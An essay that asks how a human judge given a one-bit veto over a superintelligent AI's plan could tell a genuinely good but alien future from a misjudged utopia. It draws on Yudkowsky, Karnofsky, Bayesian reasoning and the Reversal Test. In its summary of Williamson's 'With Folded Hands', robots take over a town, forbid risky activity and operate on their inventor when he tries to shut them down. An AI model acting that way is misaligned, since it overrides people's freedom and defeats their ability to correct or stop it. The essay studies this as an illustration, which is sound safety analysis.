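# How to tell a misjudged utopia from a good future that only feels alien

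## The problem of judging a future that horrifies the judge

A utopia is an imagined society where life goes very well, and a dystopia is one where it goes very badly. Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 from the Greek for "no place", punning on *eutopia*, "good place". Strictly, a eutopia is a future that really is good, not one that only looks good or that somebody meant to be good.

The difference matters a great deal if a powerful AI arranges the future. The AI might try to benefit people and still produce a misjudged utopia, a world that goes wrong because the AI misunderstood what people value. Suppose someone sees the planned world beforehand and finds it repellent. The AI may have human values wrong, or the viewer may be feeling parochial discomfort, an aversion that comes from the viewer's own time, habits or upbringing rather than from anything bad in the future. The aversion can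 feel the same to the viewer in either case.

Even ordinary descriptions of ideal societies run into this problem. In *Why describing utopia goes badly*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe a world of people living very differently from one another, and alien because anything far from the status quo rubs many people the wrong way. His companion post, *Visualizing utopia*, includes a "maximally radical utopia" of permanent happiness, which might take the form of one nice moment repeated forever, with no memory of the past to make it boring. Karnofsky thinks many people would call that a dystopia, but they would be relying on their reaction to the description, and it is unclear whether that reaction is a reliable guide to whether such a future is good.

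### The claim that a good future will horrify us

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, thinks any future worth having would raise this problem. He made the claim in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper about what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do. His proposal, CEV for short, is that the AI act on the wishes people would agree on if they were better informed, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky worries about what the programmers would do if they took the obvious precaution of looking at where this leads before they let the AI act.

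Yudkowsky imagines the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others would see federal law forcing every state to accept a few whites' opinion about whether blacks were people. He thinks most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He argues that we are in the same position toward our own descendants, so something about the far future will horrify us, and that this "is guaranteed because things will get better."

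His examples of what might horrify us include the end of private property, legal rape, and the forced uploading of everyone's mind into computers, though he doesn't predict any of these. The list is awkward for him because a reader could grant that the end of private property might turn out to be progress and still take legal rape as proof that something had gone terribly wrong, and the example of America in 1800 doesn't show how to tell the two apart.

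Yudkowsky restated the idea in a January 2009 blog post, *Eutopia is Scary*, this time with Benjamin Franklin visiting the early 21st century. Yudkowsky supposes that Franklin is smart and forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved, but that he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Anyone judging a future should keep in mind that they could likewise approve of it as a whole and still be horrified by parts of it.

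In the post, Yudkowsky argues that good outcomes would themselves unsettle us: "the Future would discomfort us because it is better." He excludes utopias with a dark secret and good ends reached by evil means. He thinks literary utopias fail because their writers wanted to depict something comforting and safe, and he borrows George Orwell's complaint that the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels* are dreary creatures whose main concern is to avoid fuss.

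Yudkowsky also cautions that a shocking future is not necessarily a good one, and he considers "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs. Most possible changes to the world are changes toward disorder, and very few discomforts come from things getting better. So even if every good future would shock us, most of the futures that would shock us are bad.

The next post in the series, *Building Weirdtopia*, turns the idea into an exercise. Yudkowsky observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral sensibilities their author started with. A libertarian likes the free-market paradise, hates the regulated hell, and comes away from either thinking "I was right all along". So he asks for a third kind of world, a *weirdtopia*, which offends the author's sensibilities and is at least arguably better than the utopia. He gives an example for public understanding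 of science and leaves economics, sex, government, technology and cognition blank. He cautions that some of our sensibilities are right and that not every idea of this kind is good, so somebody still has to judge the candidates the exercise produces.

### One bit

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky describes a *Last Judge* whom the programmers might appoint, a person they choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge looks at the predicted outcome of the AI's plan and returns a single bit, 1 or 0. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a sound theory of AI safety would call for such a person at all.

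Yudkowsky limits the judge's answer to one bit because he wants the programmers to be able to stop the process but not steer it. Picking one outcome from a menu of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits, so a judge who could look through sixteen proposed futures and choose a favorite would exert four bits of control over what happens to everyone else. Yudkowsky would tolerate about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a website for explaining AI alignment, he suggests enforcing the limit physically. The judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information about the refused future reaches the programmers.

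The judge's job is harder because they can only accept or reject a future as a whole. If a future is wonderful in most respects but revolting in one, they can't ask for the same world with, say, civil liberties added.

Yudkowsky gives an example of a case the judge might have to decide. Suppose an AI respects each individual's own extrapolated wishes and nobody else's. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so the AI might let infants develop into something else entirely. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the sage justifications in moral philosophy, and has to decide. Yudkowsky thinks that outcome is wrong, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers.

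Four things can happen to a judge who goes by feeling alone:

| | The future is good | The future is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **It feels acceptable** | Rightly approves | Approves a bad future: a **miss** |
| **It feels horrifying** | Refuses a good future: a **false alarm** | Rightly refuses |

The Arbital page gives an example of each error. In the first, ancient Greeks build a superintelligence, peek at the future it would bring about, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they reject the future for that reason, they raise a false alarm. In the second, they virtuously decline to peek, and a flaw nobody noticed in their design leads the AI to turn their world into paperclips. This is a miss, because they let a bad plan through without looking at it.

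The 2004 claim affects the top left cell of the table. If every good future contains something horrifying, and one horrifying feature is enough to make the whole future feel horrifying, that cell is empty. A judge who goes by feeling would then reject every good future, so every approval would be a miss. A judge can avoid this, as Franklin did, by asking about the whole future despite being disgusted by part of it. This requires a way to weigh the disgust, which the table doesn't provide.

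### The hidden textbooks and the protective robots

Two imagined worlds make the problem concrete. Neither should arrive with its author's verdict attached, because no Last Judge would get one.

In *Eutopia is Scary* and *Building Weirdtopia*, Yudkowsky imagines a world without open textbooks. People there treat talking about science in public the way we treat spoiling a film. They pursue science intensely, but in private. Groups that work together guard their knowledge with fearsome initiation rituals, because members need them to feel they have learned a secret of the universe. Someone you meet may know only very basic science and yet have personally done revolutionary work in it, as you have, but the two of you can't compare notes.

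He built this world by adding every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him, and he never deliberately made the world worse. As an advocate of science, he had cherished the idea of science as the public knowledge of humankind, so he removed it. To his surprise, the result started to attract him, and he began to think that maybe all textbooks do is take the fun out of science.

He gives two reasons for thinking this is a good world. The first is that discovering something is better than being told it, which is a claim about value. The second, which he gives in the comments, is that hiding the textbooks is a way "to spread science more effectively". That is a claim about how people learn, and it could be false. One commenter pointed out that most people lack the equipment to repeat the experiment that led Rutherford to the atomic nucleus. Another said that if real life had a walkthrough,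 like the guides players write for video games, he would mostly leave it locked away, but would search it for a cure for cancer because some things justify a little cheating.

The cancer objection is serious, but whether it succeeds depends on facts that the posts leave open. Yudkowsky favors a loud and scary future "so long as no one dies permanently". If nobody in the hidden-textbook world dies because a neighbor is keeping knowledge secret, the secrecy does far less harm than it would in our world. A judge would also want to know what happens to a person who publishes anyway and whether those who hate the arrangement can leave, but Yudkowsky doesn't explain either.

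The protective robots come from "With Folded Hands", a story by Jack Williamson in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947). Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, walks past a new shop and meets a humanoid, a small, graceful black robot with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm" on its chest. It tells him that its kind have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. It hands him a booklet of before-and-after pictures of a woman who toils at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, then relaxes while a humanoid does the work. Underhill thinks women will find it irresistible. That same evening he whistles while he mends a screen door with a hammer and nails, the kind of work that none of the pictures shows anyone giving up.

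The takeover is mostly peaceful. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, a review of the story, property owners sign all their assets over to the humanoids in return for lifelong service, and Underhill refuses and goes bankrupt. To carry out their directive, the humanoids forbid anything in human life that is dangerous, exciting or new, as Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* summarizes it. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids and tries to shut them down. They operate on him and tell him that a brain tumor had given him the delusion that he created them. At the end, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, Underhill accepts their service and silently laments the prison he now lives in.

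Yudkowsky uses the story to illustrate good engineering applied to too short a list of values. The robots protect life and prevent pain and distress, but "care nothing for those other things that humans love, such as liberty". He considers this disaster unlikely, because careless programmers would in most cases simply kill everyone. The harm comes from the values that the designers leave out. What people care about can be represented as a sum of hundreds of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …. Designers who write down ten fine principles transfer at best rough copies of ten components, and the AI then tramples whatever the other components stood for.

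Although Williamson wrote the humanoids as a horror, readers of the novel that followed did not find them easy to judge. The novel ends with the humanoids' opponents won over by brainwashing. Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he had meant this as a tragedy, but he recalled that no two of about fifty newspaper reviews gave the same interpretation of the ending.

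### What would count as a mistake

So far "good" and "mistake" have gone undefined. At least three standards are available, and the judge's question changes with each.

On one standard, the AI makes a mistake if it builds what people do not want now. The judge is in effect polling people alive today on whether they would take this world if someone offered it. If the world horrifies most of them, it fails, even if their horror is parochial. The hidden textbooks would probably fail, given that Yudkowsky reports getting flak merely for presenting the case. The robots might well pass, at least among voters who had read the booklet and not the list of prohibitions, so the verdict on the robots depends on how someone words the offer.

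Yudkowsky rejects this standard with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A honors his *decision* but ignores his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. By the standard of volition, an AI makes a mistake when it builds what people would not want after idealized reflection. The judge therefore has to predict whether they would still recoil if they understood this world as well as they could. Yudkowsky tried something similar on a smaller scale when he imagined the hidden textbooks at length and found his objections fading. But he also calls the imagined world seductive and admits that he had to make an effort not to be drawn in. His objections may have faded because he reflected his way past a prejudice or because a vivid daydream wore him down, and only the first would count in the textbooks' favor.

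Many people believe that some things are wrong no matter what anyone wants, even on reflection. Yudkowsky raises a case against himself in which this standard and the reflective one give different answers. If most people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters themselves. An AI that enacted it would have read humanity's reflective wishes correctly but done something monstrous. For a judge who believes in wrongs of this kind, the question is whether the future is good, and a forecast of anyone's opinion is at most evidence.

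When a correspondent pressed him on this, Yudkowsky replied that an AI has nowhere to look up an inalienable right except in the minds of the people who perceive it. His reply concerns how an AI could learn of such a right, and doesn't refute the standard itself. The Arbital page goes further and equates what a speaker means by "right" with that speaker's own extrapolated volition. If that is correct, the last two standards are the same for any single judge, though the judge can still find that the rest of humanity would reach a different conclusion on reflection.

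Which standard to use remains in dispute. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) advises against giving an AI any final conception of the good. The AI should instead protect a minimum of welfare and preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs in order to keep developing. A judge who took that advice would ask whether the inhabitants of a future could still discover that it was a mistake and act on that. The humanoids' future fails this test because they operate on people who object. For the hidden textbooks, the answer depends on whether the ban on public discussion covers only physics.

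## Whether a good future must feel alien, and what horror then proves

How much weight a judge should give to horror at a future depends on how often good futures cause it. Horror is a serious warning if few good futures cause it, but the judge learns almost nothing from it if nearly all of them do.

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky expects "something about the Future" to shock people who arrive "without slow adaptation". This means at least one feature will shock them at first sight, which is a much weaker prediction than that the whole will repel them. The weaker prediction can easily come true. Suppose a future differs from the present in fifty ways that a visitor would notice, and each difference has an independent 5% chance of horrifying them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The chance is high because there are many differences, whether or not they are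 improvements.

### Why a good future might have to feel alien

Yudkowsky argues mainly from history. Besides imagining Franklin brought forward in time, he looks at the past and finds films from the 1940s and 1950s more alien than modern films set hundreds of years in the future. A man in a 1950 film may slap a woman, and four centuries earlier people set cats on fire for entertainment. He reasons that if the past looks this bad to us, the present would look just as strange to people in the past.

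A commenter on the forum post *What if AI development goes well* stretches the comparison to a thousand years by imagining how someone would explain a modern Western country to an educated subject of a medieval monarchy. The listener would ask who keeps order if God did not appoint the head of state, how peasants and even women come to do intellectual work, and why God has not punished lending at interest with floods and plagues. The commenter expects advanced AI to change society at least as much again, so any plausible account of life afterwards will sound weird. But the medieval listener is "utterly baffled", which doesn't necessarily mean horrified.

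Another argument starts from how hard an AI would optimize. Most people judge how well things are going by several rough standards, such as pleasure, satisfied wishes and meaning, and in ordinary cases these give the same answer. Someone starving in a war zone is worse off by any of them than someone well fed and among friends. The standards start to give different answers when we compare people who are doing well. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel.

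The gap between two standards grows as an AI searches harder for futures that score well on the first. Suppose every possible future has a score on each standard, both sets of scores are normally distributed, and their correlation is ρ = 0.9. If the AI picks a future *z* standard deviations above average on the first standard, that future's expected score on the second is ρ*z*, a shortfall of (1 − ρ)*z*. The shortfall is 0.1 standard deviations at *z* = 1 and 0.6 at *z* = 6.

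This alone isn't frightening, because a future that scores 6 on one standard and 5.4 on the other is superb on both. For the future to be horrifying, the correlation between the standards has to break down outside familiar situations, as it plausibly does with moral theories. People who care only about pleasure and people who care most about self-government both want to feed the hungry. But if the first group had unlimited power, their theory would recommend turning all available matter into whatever feels pleasure most intensely, which the second group would call a catastrophe.

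The argument gives a reason to expect horror only at a future that an AI has pushed to the extreme of one precise standard. An AI could instead keep to futures on which the standards still agree. And if the judge recoils because the AI has sacrificed most of what they care about to maximize one part of it, their horror reflects a real loss rather than parochial discomfort.

The last argument is that a good future may feel alien because of who lives in it. If minds can run on computers, a good future may contain many people whose desires and pleasures have no human counterpart, and a world that suits them could bewilder a human visitor. The moral philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

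That is a reason to expect the judge not to understand such a future, but it doesn't settle how the judge will feel about it. Many people are thrilled by the thought of truly alien minds. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends "Chaser 6", a story that relies heavily on digital people, and expects some readers to see it as a utopia and others as a dystopia.

### Distance and improvement

A commenter found a gap in the historical argument in a 2013 discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary*. A cold, dirty European peasant sent from the winter of the year 1000 *back* a thousand years to Rome would gain hot water and public baths, but the worship of many gods would probably horrify him. It would do so whether Rome was on balance better or worse than his village. His horror therefore shows how unfamiliar Rome is to him, and a change for the better or for the worse could be just as unfamiliar.

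This undermines Yudkowsky's explanation that the future would discomfort us "because it is better". If anything, it supports the prediction that a good future would shock us, since a good future is presumably also far away. But if distance causes the shock, then bad futures at the same distance shock us just as much, and the judge can't use the shock to tell good futures from bad ones.

The same commenter raises the case of Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian essayist who despised democracy. Carlyle would find the present disgusting but not surprising, and would say "I told you so". This is a problem for the historical argument, which expects a visitor from the past to react like Yudkowsky's Franklin, who is shocked and then agrees that life has improved. Carlyle would understand what had happened and still condemn it. Another commenter suggests attaching a subscript to words like "right" to show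 whose standard is in use, and doubts that the world has gone right by the past person's standard.

The premise that history shows improvement rests partly on hindsight, because people alive now judge the path from 1800 to 2000 by the values it led to. If the defenders of slavery had won, their descendants might also see those two centuries as progress. This is no reason to doubt that abolition was good, but it means we can't treat each case in which people were horrified and wrong as a neutral observation of how horror relates to goodness. Some improvements avoid this problem because a visitor from the past would recognize them too, as Franklin would be glad that fewer children die even without modern values.

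People tend to judge the moral change in their own lifetimes harshly, though. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents saw a decline. The same was true of 86% of 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries. In one of the pair's own studies, Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. The average rating was 5.20 for the year the respondent was born, 4.89 for the year they turned twenty, and 4.28 for 2020.

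If these people were right, their reports about the present should have worsened over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, such as whether the respondent was treated with respect all day yesterday. About 4.5 million people answered them between 1965 and 2020, and their answers showed no decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive a decline because they mostly hear about bad behavior in the present, while their memories of past bad behavior fade or become less upsetting. If so, the perceived decline should shrink or even reverse when people rate those who lived before they were born, whom they can't remember, and it does.

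A judge should therefore discount a general feeling that the people of the future have become worse, because most people feel that way about those around them without good reason. The evidence supports little beyond that, since respondents compared a remembered past with the present and didn't judge a future society. They were also rating everyday decency, while a judge may be horrified by something far more serious, such as legal rape. When pollsters asked about specific issues where society had clearly progressed, respondents often recognized it. 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said so for gay people. Respondents answered these specific questions fairly well despite their mistaken sense of general decline, which is a reason for the judge to name exactly what horrifies them.

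### Futures that stay familiar

The strong form of the claim is false if some good future would horrify nobody. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes one in which everything is exactly as it is today, except that cancer does not exist. He then suggests removing other things that almost everyone agrees are bad, such as hunger and racism. He calls this the conservative end of a spectrum, with permanent bliss at the radical end.

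The worlds in between differ in how much of the present they keep. In one, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people put their energy into art, games and science on a scale that is impossible now. One artwork takes its audience through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, so that they can walk into a bar after the divorce and hear a song that fits the moment. People call the whole experience a "song". People still face jealousy, cliques and disappointing careers. The next world is the same, except that meditation has made nearly everyone much calmer. Karnofsky concedes that it already feels a bit more dull, homogeneous and alien.

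Karnofsky's last world lets people choose among the others. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors and picks both a world and a rule for reconsidering, such as returning automatically after ten years. Citizens live long enough to try each world about twice, for sixty or seventy years each time. He finds this world fairly satisfying, though he wouldn't say that of any of the four behind the doors.

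A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that a tidied-up present is good but not very good. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a "common-sense utopia" where cooperation has replaced war, nature has recovered, and people choose among diverse cultures. It then compares getting this world for certain with a gamble in which humanity has nine chances in ten of dying out within a few hundred years and one in ten of reaching the best future possible. It argues that our strong intuitive preference for the safe option is mistaken. One reason it gives is that most people overlook moral catastrophes in the present, so a future that seems fine to us could contain them too.

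MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supports this with a model in which a future's value is the product of several factors. If there are ten factors and a pleasant, familiar world scores half marks on each, its value is 0.5¹⁰, or about a tenth of one percent of the maximum. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions against picturing our own world with all the harm removed as barren or hollow, even though it might reach only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

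Whether a good future must feel alien depends on how good it has to be. A world without cancer is a counterexample if "good" means much better than now, but not if it means close to the best possible. The lower bar seems right for a Last Judge, who isn't ranking the proposal against every possible future. In practice, however, the judge would be evaluating a superintelligent AI's proposal. An AI that can redesign everything may have little reason to stop at curing cancer, so the good futures that reach the judge could be much stranger than a good future needs to be.

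Karnofsky also thinks it matters how we get there. Many things about the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years, one step at a time, might feel okay about it. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World*, rejecting utopianism altogether and holding that progress comes only through piecemeal, tentative improvements. On this view, much of the judge's horror comes from skipping the steps, which a Last Judge does by design.

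But a series of acceptable steps can lead somewhere terrible. In "With Folded Hands" the humanoids take over the town one signed contract at a time.

### What people make of utopias on paper

Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people, recruited online through Positly, about which ideal societies they like. He took descriptions from existing writings, many of them in an anthology called *The Utopia Reader*, and added some of his own. He reports on Cold Takes that no utopia averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

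The utopia that did best with Karnofsky's respondents was a world that gives everyone freedom. People in it can do whatever they like if they don't interfere with others, and everyone can afford whatever they want. The result surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he wrote around government "performed horribly".

Single properties scored much higher than whole worlds. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5. We would expect this if a full description gives each reader more chances to find something they dislike, as in the calculation with fifty differences.

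Karnofsky thinks utopias seem dull partly because people bond over hardship and over jokes at someone's expense, so a world without conflict seems to lack friendship too. Any particular way of life appeals to only a small fraction of readers, and describing it as everyone's life makes it sound compulsory. Real life is also richer than any description, so readers feel that something is missing.

Karnofsky catches himself reacting this way to *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Each sentence of a summary strikes him as an improvement on life today, with four hours of work a day, ample food, and time for music and chess. Yet he can't help picturing fake smiles and "a vague, ominous pressure not to complain". When the summary adds that the community raises children together and makes it taboo to thank people, he starts imagining brainwashing, and the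 place reminds him of *Brave New World*. Karnofsky added the fake smiles and the brainwashing himself, since neither is in the summary. Someone who judges a utopia this way will be horrified partly by details that nobody proposed.

The survey is weak evidence about horror. An average below 4 could mean that most people were lukewarm, or that some loved a world that others hated. The winning description also had an advantage because it states that everyone in it feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled, though a version without that line still came third. *What if AI development goes well* takes the results to confirm that utopias without room for different ways of life are unpopular, which seems fair for this sample. But the winner doesn't describe daily life, so each reader can imagine one they would enjoy. A Last Judge can't rely on that abstract appeal of freedom, because the judge sees what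 people actually did with it.

Psychologists have also asked ordinary people for their own ideals. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) found that a majority of their samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States converged on four visions: a modern green utopia, a primitivist one, a futurist one and a religious one. All four are recognizable from present-day politics and religion. That may only mean that people build ideals out of what they know, so it is weak evidence about whether a better society would look familiar. The finding does suggest that a judge's horror will depend on which vision they start from, since a futurist's utopia could easily dismay a primitivist.

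### What horror is worth

Bayes' rule turns all this into a calculation. In its odds form,

odds that the future is bad, given horror = prior odds × P(horror | bad) / P(horror | good).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the future is bad than if it is good. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the probability that the future is bad.

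Suppose that before looking, the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the future is bad (odds of 3 to 7), and that 95% of bad futures would horrify them. If Yudkowsky is nearly right and 90% of good futures would horrify them too, horror is only 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 times as likely in a bad future as in a good one. Horror then raises the odds from 0.429 to 0.452, a probability of about 31%. If only 20% of good futures would horrify them, the ratio is 4.75 and the probability rises to about 67%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

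| Good futures that horrify | Likelihood ratio of horror | Chance the future is bad, after horror | Chance the future is bad, after no horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 45% | 4% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 67% | 3% |

The calculation also shows why Yudkowsky can say both that every good future would shock us and that being shocking is no reason to think a future good. If all good futures horrify us, the ratio is 0.95, and horror lowers the chance of a bad future from 30% to 29%, the largest drop possible. A judge who is 90% sure that the future is bad should still be about 90% sure after being horrified.

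The 95% figure may also be too high. A misjudged utopia is a failed attempt to please people, and some of these failures look pleasant. If the humanoids and their booklet are typical, far fewer than 95% of bad futures would horrify people at first sight, and horror would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

Which row applies depends on exactly what the judge reports. "Something in this future horrifies me" probably belongs near the top, because any very different world contains many things that could horrify the judge. A specific complaint can be much stronger evidence, and the judge should estimate its ratio separately. Yudkowsky's examples of what might horrify us include the end of private property and legal rape. A judge might guess that private property has ended in one bad future in five and in one good future in eight. The ratio is then 1.6, which raises a 30% chance that the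 future is bad to 41%. The same judge might guess that rape is legal in one bad future in fifty but in only one good future in five thousand. That ratio is 100, which raises the 30% chance to 98%.

This explains how someone can accept the end of private property as possible progress and still treat legal rape as close to proof of disaster, even though both horrify them. But the judge took the second pair of numbers from their own moral views. An abolitionist in 1800 could have assigned a ratio of 100 to interracial marriage just as confidently, and the result from Bayes' rule would have reflected that prejudice.

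### Horror that lasts and horror that fades

The judge can learn more from their horror by waiting to see whether it lasts. Suppose that 90% of good futures horrify at first sight, but only 20% still do once the judge knows them well, and that the figures for bad futures are 95% and 80%. Initial horror is then very weak evidence of a bad future, with a ratio of 1.06 as before. Horror that lasts has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, which raises a 30% chance of a bad future to 63%. Horror that fades has a ratio of 0.15 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21, which lowers the chance to about 8%.

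Waiting helps only if people get used to good futures more readily than to bad ones. Suppose the judge often gets used to bad futures too, so that horror lasts for just 40% of them. The probability that the future is bad is then 46% if the horror lasts and 25% if it fades, and the 25% is close to the judge's initial estimate.

Underhill first meets the humanoids as a polite robot with an attractive booklet, and his horror grows as he learns what they forbid. Yudkowsky's reaction to the hidden textbooks changed in the opposite direction. They offended him immediately, but he warmed to them as he filled in the details. On the first set of figures, this change would count in favor of the textbooks.

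His own account makes it less reassuring. Besides the textbooks, he reconsidered personal competition, which he had thought of as a zero-sum game and began to see as a legitimate motive. Then he "began to worry that peace, democracy, market economies" might be in question too, and broke off before finishing the sentence. He suspects that a world is more of a trap when it fits a single person too well, and this one came from his own imagination. A judge who hears that someone's attachment to peace and democracy is also weakening has reason to distrust the daydream.

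Yudkowsky also could not repeat the experiment, because no world he has imagined since has shocked him as much. Someone who has grown used to one strange future may no longer have a fresh reaction to the next.

### Why more judges add so little

Asking more people is an obvious precaution, and it would work extremely well if their reactions were independent. If each judge's horror multiplied the odds of a bad future by 4.75, two horrified judges would raise a 30% chance to 91%, three would raise it to 98%, and ten would multiply the odds by almost six million.

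People from the same culture don't react independently. Suppose a good future horrifies any one judge 20% of the time, and three-quarters of those cases come from a taboo their whole culture shares. Then everyone from that culture recoils at 15% of good futures, so unanimous horror has at least a 15% chance if the future is good, however many of them the programmers ask. If a bad future horrifies any one judge 95% of the time, unanimous horror has at most a 95% chance, since a group can't be unanimous more often than any one member is horrified. Unanimous horror is therefore at most 0.95 / 0.15 ≈ 6.3 times as likely if the future is bad as if it is good.

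One horrified judge raises the probability from 30% to 67%, but a million who all agree can raise it no higher than 73%. A hundred abolitionists from 1800 who recoiled from interracial marriage would likewise have provided little more evidence than one, because each additional abolitionist would mostly have confirmed that abolitionists of the time shared the taboo.

A large self-selected sample has the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* collected views on advanced AI from 14,866 people who chose to answer questions accompanying Max Tegmark's book on the subject. A sample that large makes chance errors tiny, but it doesn't reduce any bias in who chose to respond.

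To add evidence, the programmers would need judges whose taboos have different sources. Choosing them by nationality may not be enough, because Fernando and colleagues found the same four visions in all four countries, though in different proportions. A primitivist and a futurist from the same town might make a better pair than two futurists from Australia and China. If the primitivist and the futurist both recoil from the same feature of a future, a shared taboo is less likely to be the reason.

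## Testing whether the discomfort is only prejudice

Once a judge can name what horrifies them about a future, they can test the reaction. They can check whether they just prefer what they are used to, whether the same reaction would have made earlier people reject changes that turned out well, and whether its source responds to something that is actually bad. If the reaction fails these tests, the judge should expect to feel it about many good futures too, and should give it a lower likelihood ratio as evidence that this future is bad. The ratio needn't fall to 1, because a prejudiced person can still be right.

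### Reversing the change

People often prefer an option because they already have it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call this preference *status quo bias* when it is inappropriate. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers who had much more reliable service than the others, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% wanted the reliable kind.

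To detect the bias, Bostrom and Ord propose the *Reversal Test*. It applies to a parameter, meaning a quantity that can go up or down:

1. Someone thinks that changing the parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad overall too, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters.
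4. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on local optima being rare. A local optimum is a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. If a parameter can take many values and few are local optima, it would be surprising if the present value happened to be one.

Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence. Many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would turn out badly, but hardly any of them would welcome a safe way to lower it, so they need to explain why the present level is about right. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American government advisory body then led by Leon Kass, took the same position on the human lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy*, the Council raised problems with much longer lives and denied wanting shorter ones, but did not explain why the present length should be best.

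People sometimes have good reason to oppose changing a parameter in either direction. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would leave us with clothes, vehicles and buildings of the wrong size, so a person can oppose making people either taller or shorter without being biased. Evolution has probably put the ratio of heart size to body size near its best value. Risk can also justify leaving a parameter alone if the expected losses from changing it exceed the expected gains. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook another way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

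For the protective robots, the obvious parameter is how much protection people get from their own choices. A libertarian judge who wants less protection than today passes immediately, since they don't claim that the present level is best. A judge who would keep seat-belt laws and building codes has to explain why the best level is close to the present one. They could argue that the first few safety rules save many lives and take away little freedom, while each further rule saves fewer lives and takes away more freedom. The present level doesn't have to be exactly right for this argument to work, as long as the best level falls short of a ban on hammers.

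Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. This matters more to a Last Judge than to a bioethicist, because a superintelligent AI's proposal would probably involve very large changes to nearly every parameter.

The hidden textbooks show another weakness of the test. If the parameter is how freely people can get scientific knowledge, a judge who dislikes the secrecy would probably welcome more openness than we have now, and so passes. If the parameter is instead how much people discover for themselves, the same judge might object both to more discovery and to less, say in a world where a device whispers the answer to every puzzle before anyone can try it. The judge would then have to explain why both changes would be bad. Both parameters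 describe the change accurately, so a judge can choose whichever one gives the result they want.

### Reversing it twice

Some explanations, especially the cost of change, are hard to weigh, and status quo bias can distort the weighing as well. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a *Double Reversal Test* for anyone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad:

1. Imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the parameter in one direction. Ask whether it would be good to intervene so that the parameter stays where it is.
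2. If so, imagine that the natural factor is later about to vanish. Ask whether it would be good to reverse the intervention.
3. If not, there is a strong prima facie case that the intervention would be good even without the natural factor.

In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than people were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would pour more poison into the water to prevent that. If so, it is hard to see why the therapy would have had bad consequences if the water had been clean all along.

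We can tell the same story about the humanoids. Suppose a change in the atmosphere makes household tools far more dangerous, and we let humanoids do all the hammering, which keeps the accident rate where it was. Years later the atmosphere changes back, and the tools are as safe as they used to be. Most people would presumably want their hammers back, even though leaving the hammering to humanoids had become normal. If so, status quo bias doesn't explain the objection to the humanoids, because the objection remains when they are the status quo.

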